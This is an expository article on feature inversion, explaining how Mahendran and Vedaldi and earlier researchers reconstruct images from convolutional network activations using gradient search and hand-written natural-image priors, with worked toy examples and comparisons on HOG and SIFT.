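# Feature inversion: reconstructing images from a neural network's activations under natural-image priors

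## What a layer's activations are and why they cannot simply be run backwards

Feature inversion is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. It starts from the numbers that one layer computed for a photograph and searches for an image that would make the layer compute those numbers again. Researchers use it to find out how much information about the photograph remains at a given depth of the network. For example, the numbers might still determine a bird's colour or position, or only that there is a bird. The numbers rarely correspond to just one image, so most methods also use assumptions about what photographs look like. Much of the research concerns how to express those assumptions and how much of the result comes from them.

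### From pixels to a code

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A colour picture 227 pixels high and 227 wide has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 154,587 in all. A neural network for images passes this grid through a chain of layers. Each layer calculates a new set of numbers, its activations, from the numbers it receives from the layer before. This calculation depends on weights, which training adjusts until the last layer gives the right answers on a large set of examples. Much of the early work on inversion used AlexNet, a network that Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained in 2012 to sort pictures into 1,000 classes, using 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection.

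AlexNet is a convolutional network. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels underneath by the weights and adds up the products. A filter with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right gives a large number where a dark area lies to the left of a light one, so it detects that kind of edge. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, which move four pixels at a time. The size of this step is called the stride. With a long stride, fine detail can be lost or appear as a false coarse pattern (aliasing). Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found such artefacts in AlexNet's second layer. They reduced the first layer's filters to 7 pixels square and its stride to two. The first two layers then retained much more information, and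 the network classified images better.

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, follows the convolution and replaces every negative number with zero. This loses the size of each negative response, unless another filter in the layer carries the same information with the sign reversed. Max-pooling keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, three by three in AlexNet, and discards the smaller ones and the exact position of the largest. Normalisation divides each response by a measure of how strong the responses around it are. This removes most information about contrast, so a photograph and a faded copy of it produce nearly the same activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, note that rescaling the pixel values still has some effect in the first few layers, because those layers also add constants suited to the usual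 range of pixel values.

A row of five pixels is enough to show how the losses accumulate. Suppose the filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, pooling takes the larger of each pair of results, and normalisation divides by the total.

| Step | Row A | Row B | Row C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 10, 10, 50, 50, 20 | 80, 120, 120, 90, 5 | 10, 10, 90, 90, 30 |
| Convolution | 0, 40, 0, −30 | 40, 0, −30, −85 | 0, 80, 0, −60 |
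| ReLU | 0, 40, 0, 0 | 40, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 80, 0, 0 |
| Max-pooling | 40, 0 | 40, 0 | 80, 0 |
| Normalisation | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Row B is brighter than row A, its step up comes one pixel earlier, and it ends in a steep drop that row A lacks. Row C has twice the contrast of row A. All three rows produce the same output, 1, 0, so it is impossible to work out from those two numbers which row they came from.

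A real network has far more filters, and they overlap, so its early layers lose much less information than this toy example does. AlexNet's first convolution outputs 290,400 numbers (96 filters at 55 × 55 positions), nearly twice the 154,587 pixel values it takes in. The final layer outputs only 1,000 numbers, one per class, which are too few to determine the pixel values. Any image's pixels can be changed in at least 153,587 independent directions without changing the output, to a first approximation.

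The network up to the chosen layer is the encoder, written Φ, and its output for an image x₀ is the code, Φ₀ = Φ(x₀). An inversion method may use the encoder and all its weights, but the code is its only information about x₀ itself.

### Pre-images and invariances

A pre-image of a code is any image that the encoder maps to that code, exactly or nearly. Rows A, B and C are all pre-images of 1, 0. An invariance is a change to the image that leaves the code the same, such as the doubled contrast between row A and row C. Many invariances are desirable in a classifier, which should recognize a flamingo on the left or the right of the image, in sun or in shade. But if the encoder discards the bird's position, inverting the code cannot recover it.

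Given only the code, one can be sure only of what all its pre-images have in common. A single reconstruction does not show which details the code fixed and which the search filled in. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore computed several reconstructions of the same code, each starting from different random noise. They printed five images that all match the 1,000 numbers at the end of a close copy of AlexNet and are practically equivalent to the network. When they inverted the deepest layers' codes for a photograph of a flamingo, several copies of the bird and its parts appeared, at different positions and sizes. One can infer that those codes preserve the parts of a flamingo fairly well but their arrangement only loosely, which would be very hard to tell from one reconstruction.

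Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, explicitly seek images that differ from the original but have the same code, so they measure error between codes rather than between images. They acknowledge that reconstructions can also differ because the search stops at different imperfect solutions depending on where it began. A feature that varies across reconstructions is therefore good evidence of an invariance only if every reconstruction closely matches the original's code.

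### Why the search needs a prior

Only a tiny fraction of a code's pre-images are photographs. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened the part of their method that favours natural-looking images, the reconstructions still matched the target codes very accurately but barely resembled photographs. The encoder was trained only on photographs, and this training put almost no constraint on how it responds to other images.

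The same observation explains why researchers could rebuild recognisable scenes from the output of SIFT, an older hand-designed way of describing image patches. Tatu and colleagues had shown in 2011 that adding carefully built noise can give almost any two images nearly identical SIFT descriptions, which seems to imply that the descriptions carry hardly any information. Mahendran and Vedaldi reply that such noise is very unlikely to occur in a natural image, so a description narrows down the candidates a great deal if they are all photographs.

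A natural-image prior is a rule or model that favours images with the properties of photographs, regardless of the code. Most of a typical photograph consists of smooth regions, such as sky, wall or skin, where neighbouring pixels are almost equal. Sharp edges are rare, but they are more common and more abrupt than a bell curve fitted to the differences between neighbouring pixels would predict. Photographs also have most of their power at low spatial frequencies, where spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture. The power falls steeply as frequency rises, very roughly as the inverse square of the frequency. Random noise has equal power at every frequency, which is one reason it doesn't look like a photograph.

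Probability theory gives a way to combine the two demands. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given the code is

p(x | Φ₀) ∝ p(Φ₀ | x) · p(x).

The first factor on the right measures how well x accounts for the code. The second is the prior, the probability of x among natural images. The best image has the largest product of the two, so a plausible photograph whose code matches almost perfectly scores higher than noise whose code matches perfectly. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of two penalties, one for a poor match and one for an unnatural image. Most searches minimise a sum of this kind.

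This probabilistic interpretation is only approximate. The encoder is deterministic, so strictly p(Φ₀ | x) is one for an exact pre-image and zero for every other image, and the prior would only choose among exact pre-images. In practice, researchers allow some mismatch, and the amount they allow determines how much accuracy the search can give up for a more natural image. The true p(x) for photographs is also unknown. Early priors give better scores to smooth images with a sensible range of brightness, so a blank grey square scores better than any real photograph.

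### Activation maximisation and DeconvNet

Inversion is easy to confuse with activation maximisation, which looks for an image that excites a chosen unit, a single number in a layer's output, as strongly as possible. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method, and the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) writes the task as x* = arg max aᵢ(x), where aᵢ is the activation of unit i. Because the task involves no particular photograph, maximising AlexNet's "tree frog" unit shows what drives that unit, but not how much a layer retained about a given photograph of a frog. Mahendran and Vedaldi use one algorithm for both tasks and change only the quantity to optimise, from the distance between two codes for inversion to the strength of selected activations for activation maximisation.

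To use their DeconvNet, Zeiler and Fergus run a photograph through the network, pick one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and work back down to the pixels. At each layer they undo the pooling, apply a ReLU, and convolve with flipped copies of the layer's filters. Pooling can't normally be undone because it discards the positions of the largest values, so they record those positions during the forward pass, in variables they call switches, and use them to put each value back where it came from.

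DeconvNet's pictures are crisp and look like small pieces of the original photograph. Some of that likeness comes from the switches, which are specific to that photograph and aren't part of the activation being studied. According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, a DeconvNet picture concerns how a network arrived at an output, whereas inversion shows what information the output preserves. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) supports this distinction by showing mathematically that DeconvNet's backward pass is equal or close to computing the gradient of the chosen activation. The gradient measures how sensitive the activation is to each pixel, and computing it involves no search for a matching image.

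The network in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) has no max-pooling and so no switches to record, and the DeconvNet procedure failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for its higher layers. This suggests that the switches help produce such structure, but the architecture also differed from Zeiler and Fergus's in other ways, so the missing switches may not explain the whole difference.

### Where the method came from

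The idea of running a network backwards is almost as old as back-propagation, the standard way of training one. Training by back-propagation calculates how the output error depends on each weight, then shifts the weights to reduce it. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, held the weights fixed and shifted the input instead. His network mapped three-letter windows of text to speech sounds, and he had trained it on seven words: can, car, con, wan, war, was and won. To make it spell, he set the letter units to a neutral value, fixed the desired sound at the output, and adjusted the letter units over about 50 steps. Given the sounds of "was" one after another, the procedure first produced "wos", then corrected the vowel once it received the final consonant. Williams recognized that such problems generally have too many solutions. He suggested,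 as one remedy, accepting the solution nearest to a given starting point, which amounts to a very weak prior.

Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the same kind of iterative search for multilayer networks and reported that its result is not unique and depends on the starting point. Neither paper had a model of what a realistic input looks like, which hardly matters when the input is seven words but does matter when it is an image with 154,587 pixel values.

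Priors came in through computer vision, where researchers wanted to know how much hand-designed image descriptions reveal. In 2011, Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez rebuilt photographs from SIFT descriptors in *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors*. A SIFT descriptor summarises one patch of an image in 128 numbers that record the directions in which brightness changes, but not colour or absolute contrast. The prior was a database drawn from 1,491 holiday pictures. For each descriptor, they found the most similar one in the database, pasted in its patch, blended the seams and filled the gaps smoothly. Famous buildings were recognisable and people much less so. On this evidence, the researchers warned that giving descriptors to an outside search service could expose private pictures. All the colour in the reconstructions came from the holiday pictures, so a black-and-white photograph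 came back in colour, and the main colour varied between reconstructions. The method also needed the position and shape of every patch, which is a lot of information beyond the descriptors themselves.

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013), in *HOGgles*, inverted HOG, a related description that many object detectors then used. They wanted to know why a detector had found a car in a patch of sea water, and the image they recovered from the patch's HOG description did look like a car. Because HOG ignores the level of illumination, inverting the description of a photograph of a man in a dark room revealed a wall, a lamp post and a chair that a person looking at the photograph would miss. One of their four methods computes the most probable image given the description under a simple bell-curve model. Its pictures are blurred because many slightly shifted images share one HOG description, and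 the most probable image under that model is their average. Their preferred method learned matching sets of image fragments and HOG fragments from about a million examples. People shown its pictures named the object correctly 38% of the time, compared with 19% for the usual HOG diagram and 5% by chance. Another method came closest to the original pixels, but people shown its pictures were correct only 28% of the time, so pixel accuracy was a poor guide to whether people could recognise the object.

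Vondrick and colleagues had also tried adjusting an image directly until its HOG description matched the target, and found that this worked no better than their learned fragments. A year later, Mahendran and Vedaldi got better results from the direct search. They rewrote HOG and SIFT as small convolutional networks, which made exact gradients available, and added a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels as a natural-image prior. Their average error on HOG was 28%, against 66% for the HOGgles software. They credit both the prior and the exact gradients, but the comparison does not separate the two, and it measures error as the distance between codes, which their own search minimises. The larger gain was that the search could also be used on deep networks, since it requires only gradients from an encoder. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran it on all 20 layers of their copy of AlexNet, for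 100 photographs that were not used in its training.

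## Searching for an image that matches the activations

Mahendran and Vedaldi treat the pixels of an image as adjustable numbers and change them a little at a time until the image's code is close to the target code. The encoder's weights stay fixed throughout. One run goes as follows:

1. Fill an image of the right size with random noise.
2. Run the encoder on this image x to get its code, Φ(x).
3. Measure how far Φ(x) is from the target code Φ₀, and add penalties for looking unlike a photograph.
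4. Use back-propagation to calculate how this total would change if each pixel value rose slightly.
5. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the total.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new image, and stop after about 300 rounds.

Back-propagation starts at the code, where the mismatch for each activation depends on the difference between its current value and its target, and works back through the layers. A convolution spreads each activation's share of the mismatch over the inputs under its filter, in proportion to the filter's weights. Max-pooling passes the whole share to whichever input was largest. A ReLU passes its share on only if its output was above zero, so a ReLU activation that is zero for the current image doesn't affect how the search changes the image, even if its target is large.

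One backward pass gives the derivatives for all 154,587 values of a 227 × 227 colour image and takes about as much computation as running the encoder once or twice. The alternative is to estimate derivatives numerically, by changing each pixel value slightly in turn, running the encoder again and comparing the results. For an image of that size, this takes over 150,000 extra runs per step. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, tried numerical derivatives on HOG and got poor results. They thought this was probably because HOG is very sensitive to noise and the search often ended in a local minimum, an image that no small change improves although better images exist elsewhere. Chiu and Fritz (2015), in *See the Difference*, attributed the failure to the amount of computation that numerical derivatives require.

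### The objective

The total in step 3 is the objective, and the search tries to make it as small as possible:

R(x) + C · ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖²

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the activations and their targets. Dividing it by ‖Φ₀‖², the sum of the squared target activations, gives a ratio that is zero for an exact pre-image and one for an image whose activations are all zero. The regulariser R(x) implements the natural-image prior. In the 2016 version, one part of R(x) penalises pixel values far outside the usual range, and the other penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

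The constant C sets the trade-off between matching the activations and keeping the image natural. If C is 100, reducing the mismatch by 0.01 offsets an increase of up to 1 in R(x), but if C is 1, it offsets an increase of only 0.01. A larger C therefore gives a closer match but a rougher image. In the 2014 version, Mahendran and Vedaldi put the adjustable weight on the regulariser instead, so raising C in the later version has the same effect as lowering that weight. For neural networks, they use values of C from 300 in early layers down to 1 in the deepest.

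Dividing by ‖Φ₀‖² matters because layers differ greatly in the number and size of their activations. If one layer's activations were 1,000 times larger than another's, its squared distances would be a million times larger, and a value of C that suited one layer would be useless for the other. Mahendran and Vedaldi also scale the regulariser, dividing each penalty by the number of pixels and by a typical value for photographs, so that every term is around one for a reasonable reconstruction. They report that this scaling makes a very significant difference, and that without it they had to tune the settings carefully for each kind of encoder. The 2014 version scaled its terms differently, and for HOG and SIFT the penalty on pixel range needed a weight of 216 million. In the 2016 version, both penalties have a weight of one.

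Sometimes a researcher wants to know what part of a layer retains. For this, Mahendran and Vedaldi add a mask M, a list of ones and zeros as long as the code:

‖(Φ(x) − Φ₀) ⊙ M‖² / ‖Φ₀ ⊙ M‖²

⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, so activations with a zero in the mask are left out of the comparison. They used masks to reconstruct images from the central 5 × 5 positions of a layer, and from one group of filters at a time. If no remaining activation depends on an area of the image, only the regulariser affects that area, which becomes flat.

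### An example with four pixels

Suppose an image is a row of four pixels, and the encoder records only the sum of the first two and the sum of the last two. The true image is (0, 4, 8, 0), so its code is (4, 8). Infinitely many other rows have the same code, since the first pair can be any two numbers that add up to 4, and the second pair any two that add up to 8.

A search without a regulariser might start from the noise (5, 1, 2, 2), whose code is (6, 4). The first sum is too high by 2 and the second too low by 4. Both pixels in a pair contribute equally to their sum, so each update changes them by the same amount. The search lowers the first two pixels by 1 each, raises the last two by 2 each, and ends at (4, 0, 4, 4). This matches the code exactly, but the difference of 4 between the first two pixels is left over from the noise. A search that starts from (1, 2, 6, 1) also keeps the differences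 within each pair and ends at (1.5, 2.5, 6.5, 1.5). In a real network, too, matching the code doesn't require removing noise that doesn't affect it.

We can now add a smoothness penalty, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. All the rows below have the code (4, 8), but their penalties differ widely.

| Row | How it arises | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8, 0 | True image | 96 |
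| 1.5, 2.5, 6.5, 1.5 | Search from noise, no regulariser | 42 |
| 4, 0, 4, 4 | Search from other noise, no regulariser | 32 |
| 2, 2, 4, 4 | Each pair uniform | 4 |
| 1.67, 2.33, 3.67, 4.33 | Smallest possible penalty | 2.67 |

The last row comes from writing the two pairs as (2 − s, 2 + s) and (4 − t, 4 + t), which keeps the sums right for any s and t. The penalty is then 4s² + 4t² + (2 − s − t)², which is smallest when s = t = 1/3. The true image's penalty is 36 times this minimum, so the prior counts strongly against the right answer. The code establishes only that the second pair is brighter in total than the first, and by how much, so the steady rise from left to right comes from the prior.

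That row is the solution when the code has to match exactly. With a finite C, the best row is smoother but matches the code less accurately. If C is 1 and the penalty has no scaling, the best row is (2.95, 2.98, 3.02, 3.05), which is almost blank. Keeping C at 1 but dividing the penalty by 96, its value for the true image, changes the best row to (1.96, 2.48, 3.52, 4.04). The pair sums are then about 4.4 and 7.6, reasonably close to the target. Scaling the terms matters in practice because without it, the same C can produce a good reconstruction for one encoder and a grey rectangle for another.

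A mask that keeps only the first sum would give (2, 2, 2, 2). The last two pixels no longer affect the match, so the penalty gives them the same brightness as the first two.

### How the search updates the pixels

The 2016 algorithm is a variant of AdaGrad, a method for training neural networks that gives each adjustable number its own step size. Here the adjustable numbers are the pixel values. Let g be the derivative of the objective with respect to one pixel value x. In each round, the algorithm makes four calculations for that value:

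- G ← 0.9 G + g²
- η = 1 / (1/η₀ + √G)
- μ ← 0.9 μ − η g
- x ← x + μ, clipped to the allowed range

G measures how large the recent derivatives have been, and both G and μ start at zero. While G is small, the step size η stays close to its initial value η₀. When the derivatives have been large, √G is large and the step size falls, so a pixel with steep derivatives doesn't move far faster than one with shallow derivatives. Multiplying G by 0.9 in each round gradually reduces the influence of old derivatives. Ordinary AdaGrad instead adds up all the squared derivatives since the start, so its steps keep shrinking.

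The third line adds momentum by including 0.9 of a pixel's previous change in each new one. The changes build up to as much as ten times a single step if the derivative keeps the same sign, and largely cancel if it keeps reversing. The last line stops pixel values from drifting to extremes. Mahendran and Vedaldi clip them to between −160 and 160, where negative values are possible because the average brightness has already been subtracted. They set η₀ to a hundredth of the step that would take a pixel of typical strength to zero if only the range penalty were acting.

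Mahendran and Vedaldi run the algorithm for 300 iterations. For neural networks they usually also apply jitter, randomly shifting the image by a few pixels before each run of the encoder. When they use jitter, they switch it off at the end and run another 50 iterations at a tenth of the learning rate. This slightly improves the match without obviously changing the picture. Their simpler 2014 version used momentum with a fixed learning rate for a few hundred iterations, then reduced the rate tenfold and continued until the result settled.

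They also tried L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates how the derivatives change, but it brought no significant benefit for inversion. Back-propagation through the encoder takes nearly all the computing time. On an ordinary processor of the time, inverting a shallow layer took a few seconds and a deep one a few minutes. A graphics processor was at least ten times faster.

The search may not find the best image, because the objective generally has many local minima. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that simple gradient descent was worth trying because it already worked for training deep networks, which is arguably a harder problem. That is an argument by analogy, so the evidence that the search works is how closely the finished images' codes match the target codes.

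### Why the error compares codes, and why the starts vary

Feature-space error is the distance between the reconstruction's code and the target code, while image-space error is the distance between the reconstruction and the original image. The smoothest row in the four-pixel example has a feature-space error of zero, even though its last pixel is 4.33 and the true value is 0. That difference is a failure if the reconstruction is judged by image-space error, but it is exactly what researchers look for when they study invariances.

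The feature-space error doesn't measure how much information the code contains. Suppose the encoder kept only the total brightness of the four pixels, 12. The search would return (3, 3, 3, 3) with an error of zero, although almost everything about the image is gone. The original image always has an error of zero, however much the encoder discards, so any remaining error is there because the search stopped before finding an exact match or because the regulariser pulled the image away from one.

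The almost blank row (2.95, 2.98, 3.02, 3.05) has a normalised squared error of only 9%, because the target sums, 4 and 8, are both large compared with the difference between them. An error of 9% can therefore be poor or excellent, depending on how much codes usually vary between images. The 2014 version dealt with this by dividing the distance by the average distance between the codes of different photographs. On that scale, 100% means that the reconstruction's code is as far from the target as an unrelated photograph's code typically is.

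Random starts make it possible to compare several reconstructions of one code, as with the flamingo. They also keep the original photograph out of the search. If the search began with a blurred copy of the photograph, details from the copy could survive in the reconstruction even though the code had lost them, just as the difference of 4 survived from the noise above.

Mahendran and Vedaldi checked that the variation didn't just come from searches stuck in bad local minima. They inverted AlexNet's codes for 24 photographs from 24 random starts each, and measured how much the feature-space error varied between starts. Its standard deviation was around 0.02 or less for every value of C except 1. For those values, the reconstructions matched the codes about equally well, so it is more reasonable to read their differences as invariances. The check is less reassuring when C is 1, the setting they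 use for the deepest layers.

Agreement between starts is harder to interpret than variation. In the four-pixel example with the smoothness penalty, every start leads to the same row because the objective has only one minimum. Someone who ran it 24 times might conclude that the code fixes all four pixels, but it fixes only two sums. A detail that appears in every reconstruction may therefore come from the code or from the prior.

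### The test on HOG and SIFT

Before applying the method to deep networks, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested it on two hand-designed descriptors, SIFT and HOG. SIFT, which Lowe describes in detail in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (2004), was designed to match the same object or scene across different views. It normally describes only the patches around distinctive points, but this test used dense SIFT, which describes patches on a regular grid. Dalal and Triggs introduced HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) to find people in photographs.

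HOG and SIFT both start by comparing each pixel's neighbours, left with right and above with below, to find the direction in which brightness changes fastest and the strength of the change. They then sort these changes into bins by direction. The HOG version in this test has 18 bins of 20 degrees each, and SIFT has eight of 45 degrees. Next, they add up the strengths in each bin over small square cells, eight pixels wide here, which loses most of the information about where in the cell an edge was. Finally, they group the cells into overlapping blocks, 2 × 2 for HOG and 4 × 4 for SIFT, and normalise the values within each block. Much of the information loss is deliberate. Dalal and Triggs found that fairly coarse cells and good local contrast normalisation both helped to detect people.

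The standard form of HOG puts each change in brightness entirely into the bin nearest its direction, so 8 degrees counts as 0 and 12 degrees counts as 20. SIFT divides each change between the two nearest bins, which is called bilinear binning. If HOG did the same, a change at 8 degrees would put 60% of its strength into the 0-degree bin and 40% into the 20-degree bin. Mahendran and Vedaldi also tested HOG with bilinear binning.

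The main competing method was Vondrick and colleagues' HOGgles, which uses a dictionary of roughly 1,000 paired image and HOG fragments. To invert a HOG description, it approximates the description with a weighted sum of a few HOG fragments, then adds up the matching image fragments with the same weights. It never computes the HOG description of the finished picture, so it can't detect or correct a mismatch. But it is much faster, taking two to three seconds per image, compared with 60 for the direct search on the same processor.

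Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the comparison on 100 ImageNet photographs. In the 2016 version, they set C to 100 and used no jitter. The table gives the average feature-space errors from both versions.

| Descriptor and method | 2014 version | 2016 version |
|---|---|---|
| HOG, HOGgles | 66.2% | 60.1% |
| HOG, direct search | 28.1% | 36.6% |
| HOG with bilinear binning, direct search | 10.7% | 11.6% |
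| Dense SIFT, direct search | 10.9% | 9.4% |

The columns use different error measures. The 2014 figures are distances relative to the average distance between two photographs' codes, whereas the 2016 formula divides a squared distance by the squared size of the target code. A 2016 error of 36.6% therefore corresponds to a distance of about 60% of the target code's size, which is far from an exact match. HOGgles had 2.4 times the error of the direct search in 2014 and 1.6 times in 2016. The search algorithm, the regulariser and the error measure all changed between the two versions, so we can't tell from these figures which change narrowed the gap.

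Bilinear binning made a larger difference than the choice of method. It cut the direct search's error on HOG from 36.6% to 11.6%, and the pictures also improved. One likely reason is that it makes the search easier. With standard bins, an edge stays in the same bin as it turns from 1 degree to 9, then its whole strength jumps to the next bin at 10. The search can therefore use derivatives to make an edge stronger or weaker, but they give almost no help in turning it to the right angle. With bilinear binning, every small turn changes the bin values. Bilinear binning also records directions more finely, since a 60–40 split indicates 8 degrees, while a full standard bin could mean anything from −10 to 10. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, so the high error on standard HOG is only weak evidence that standard HOG retains less of the image.

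Dense SIFT and bilinear HOG had similar errors. The 95% confidence intervals in the 2016 version are 7.7% to 11.1% for dense SIFT and 10.7% to 12.5% for bilinear HOG, while in the 2014 version bilinear HOG had the lower error. Yet the images recovered from dense SIFT were significantly more detailed. This would be expected if feature-space error measures how well a search has matched a code rather than how much information the code contains.

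Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the missing detail to HOG's stronger normalisation. HOG has finer direction bins than SIFT and the same cell size and spacing, so they rule those out as causes. But the descriptors also differ in how many numbers they store. Dense SIFT stores 128 for each patch, one for every direction in each of 16 cells, and neighbouring patches overlap. According to the 2014 version of their paper, their HOG stores 27 numbers per cell and averages the results from overlapping blocks instead of storing them separately. This averaging could also lose detail, so the evidence that normalisation is the only cause is suggestive at best.

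Chiu and Fritz also searched directly for an image that matches given HOG features, using software that calculates derivatives automatically. They dropped the penalty on pixel range and kept a smoothness penalty. In one variant, they first reconstructed a small version of the image, then enlarged it in stages and continued the search at each size. By several image-space measures, their reconstructions were closer to the originals than those from HOGgles or from Mahendran and Vedaldi's method.

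They criticise Mahendran and Vedaldi for approximating how HOG sorts directions into bins, and for relying on two strong priors with settings estimated from training images. The first criticism seems to be a misunderstanding. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe such an approximation, but they say their experiments use exact versions of both descriptors, whose output is numerically indistinguishable from that of standard software. The second criticism is fair, although the settings are only a few numbers, such as the typical strength of a pixel.

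Chiu and Fritz also explain that a search on HOG needs a smoothness penalty because HOG gives no signal in areas without strong edges, such as a clear sky. The penalty spreads brightness into these areas from their surroundings. They gave it a high weight, 100, but found that it was important only in the first few iterations, after which the distance between the codes dominated. That can be true only where HOG gives a signal, so in a patch of clear sky the brightness of the reconstruction depends on the penalty throughout the search.

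## Priors written by hand: range, smoothness, shifts and frequency

Without a regulariser, the objective measures only how well the codes match. The search usually finds a close match, but the image looks like noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw part of this trade-off in 2014, when they inverted AlexNet's last layer with three weights on their smoothness penalty. The average error between codes was 5.3% at the lowest weight and 8.5% at a weight 100 times higher, but the higher weight gave more recognisable pictures. Researchers have since written many rules by hand to keep the noise out, and each removes some artefacts, though most also add new ones.

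### Why an unconstrained search ends in noise

Some of the noise comes from the random pixel values that every search starts with. Any of this noise that doesn't affect the code remains in the image, as in the four-pixel example.

The search also adds noise, partly because of stride. With AlexNet's 11-pixel filters and stride of four, three of every four pixels along a row lie under three filter positions, and the fourth lies under two. In two dimensions, a pixel therefore lies under nine, six or four positions. Each position adds its share to the pixel's derivative during back-propagation, so some pixels tend to get updates more than twice as large as their neighbors', in a grid that repeats every four pixels. Max-pooling makes the updates more uneven, because only the largest of nine responses passes back a gradient. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) explain in *Deep Dreams Are Made of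 This* that every convolutional block adds such a checkerboard pattern to the gradient.

Another cause is how networks respond to images unlike any in their training set. Suppose the derivative of an activation with respect to each of an image's 154,587 pixel values is either 0.001 or -0.001, in an irregular pattern. Raising every value by 1 changes the activation very little, because the positive and negative effects mostly cancel. Raising the values with positive derivatives by 1 and lowering the rest by 1 changes it by about 155. A change of 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 is too small to notice, so a faint, fine-grained pattern can have a far greater effect than a visible change in brightness. Photographs almost never contain that exact pattern, so training does not reduce the network's response to it. Mahendran and Vedaldi recount that Szegedy and colleagues used such noise to make a network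 assign a picture to any class they chose. An inversion search follows the same derivatives, so it produces similar patterns unless a prior penalizes them.

### Keeping pixel values in range

The simplest of Mahendran and Vedaldi's priors is a penalty on extreme pixel values:

R_α(x) = (1 / HW) · Σ (‖x_p‖ / B)^α

H and W are the image's height and width, and the sum runs over all its pixels. The strength of pixel p, ‖x_p‖, is the square root of the sum of its three squared colour values, each value measured from the average colour. B is a typical strength, 80, and the exponent α is 6.

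The high exponent makes the penalty nearly flat inside the normal range and very steep outside it. A pixel with a strength of 40 adds 1/64 to the sum, one at 80 adds 1, one at 120 adds about 11, and one at 160 adds 64. With an exponent of 2, a pixel at 160 would add only 4, and the penalty would put relatively more pressure on ordinary pixels.

The penalty is necessary because an encoder with normalisation layers gives nearly the same code when the image's contrast doubles, so matching the code doesn't keep pixel values from growing. When Mahendran and Vedaldi used only a hard limit at 160, many pixels ended up stuck at it, so the 2016 version combines the limit with the penalty.

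Their 2014 version raised each colour value to the sixth power separately, which slightly favoured some colours over others. For example, if two pixels both have a strength of 80, but one differs from the average only in red and the other differs equally in all three colours, the 2014 penalty is nine times as large for the red pixel. The 2016 formula gives both pixels the same penalty.

The range penalty can't remove noise, because it doesn't depend on where the pixels are. Shuffling all the pixels of a photograph would leave its range penalty unchanged.

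### Total variation

Total variation does depend on where the pixels are, because it compares each pixel with the one to its right and the one below:

R_TV(x) = (1 / HWV^β) · Σ (d_right² + d_below²)^(β/2)

The two d's are the differences in value, and the sum covers every pixel and colour. V is a typical difference, about 12. The original form of total variation has β = 1, but Mahendran and Vedaldi also tried higher exponents.

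To see what β does, suppose the brightness along a row rises by 10, either in one step or in ten equal steps. Without the scaling, the penalties are as follows.

| β | One step of 10 | Ten steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 31.6 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 |

With β = 1, the penalty is the same for a sharp edge and a gradual slope. This seems to suit photographs, which contain both, but isolated bright or dark dots appeared when Mahendran and Vedaldi used it to invert AlexNet's layers. These dots, which they call spikes, appear at the places in the image that a layer samples more heavily because of stride and pooling.

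To see why, suppose the code requires one pixel to be 10 brighter than the background but does not constrain the pixels around it. For simplicity, we count each pair of neighbouring pixels separately. If only that pixel is brighter, there are four differences of 10, so the penalty is 40 with β = 1 and 400 with β = 2. Raising its four neighbours by 2.5 softens the spike, giving four differences of 7.5 and twelve of 2.5. The penalty then rises to 60 with β = 1 but falls to 300 with β = 2. With β = 1, the penalty is lowest when the bright patch is as small as possible, because a larger patch has a longer boundary in two dimensions, whereas β = 2 favours spreading the change out.

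The spikes disappeared at both β = 1.5 and β = 2, but the images were blurrier than at β = 1, because these higher exponents penalize a sharp edge far more than a gradual slope. Mahendran and Vedaldi use β = 2 as their default. Exponents below 1 match the statistics of real photographs better, because real photographs have sharp edges, but they give worse reconstructions because they make the spikes worse.

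Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that β = 2 amounts to penalising high frequencies. Apart from effects at the image's borders, the penalty then depends only on the image's power at each frequency, multiplied by roughly the square of that frequency. Under Bayes' rule, this corresponds to expecting power to fall as the inverse square of the frequency, which is about right for photographs on average. But an edge also requires waves of many frequencies to line up at the same place, which the penalty does not measure. Scrambling the positions of all the waves in a photograph would turn it into something like a cloud without changing the penalty.

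Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the deepest layers of VGG-VD-16, a network with more layers and smaller filters than AlexNet, have large green areas. They think the green probably comes from the network, since the smoothness penalty treats all colours alike and nothing else in the prior favours green. This seems reasonable, though it doesn't show that the original image's code specified green in those places.

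### Shifts and other random changes

Jitter is a prior with no penalty term of its own. In each round, the search shifts the image by a random amount τ before running the encoder, so on average it minimises

R(x) + C · E_τ[ ‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ₀‖² ] / ‖Φ₀‖²

where x_τ is the shifted image and E_τ is the average over all possible shifts. Mahendran and Vedaldi credit the idea to Google's work on "inceptionism", which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) presented in *Inceptionism*. According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, jitter compensates for the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers.

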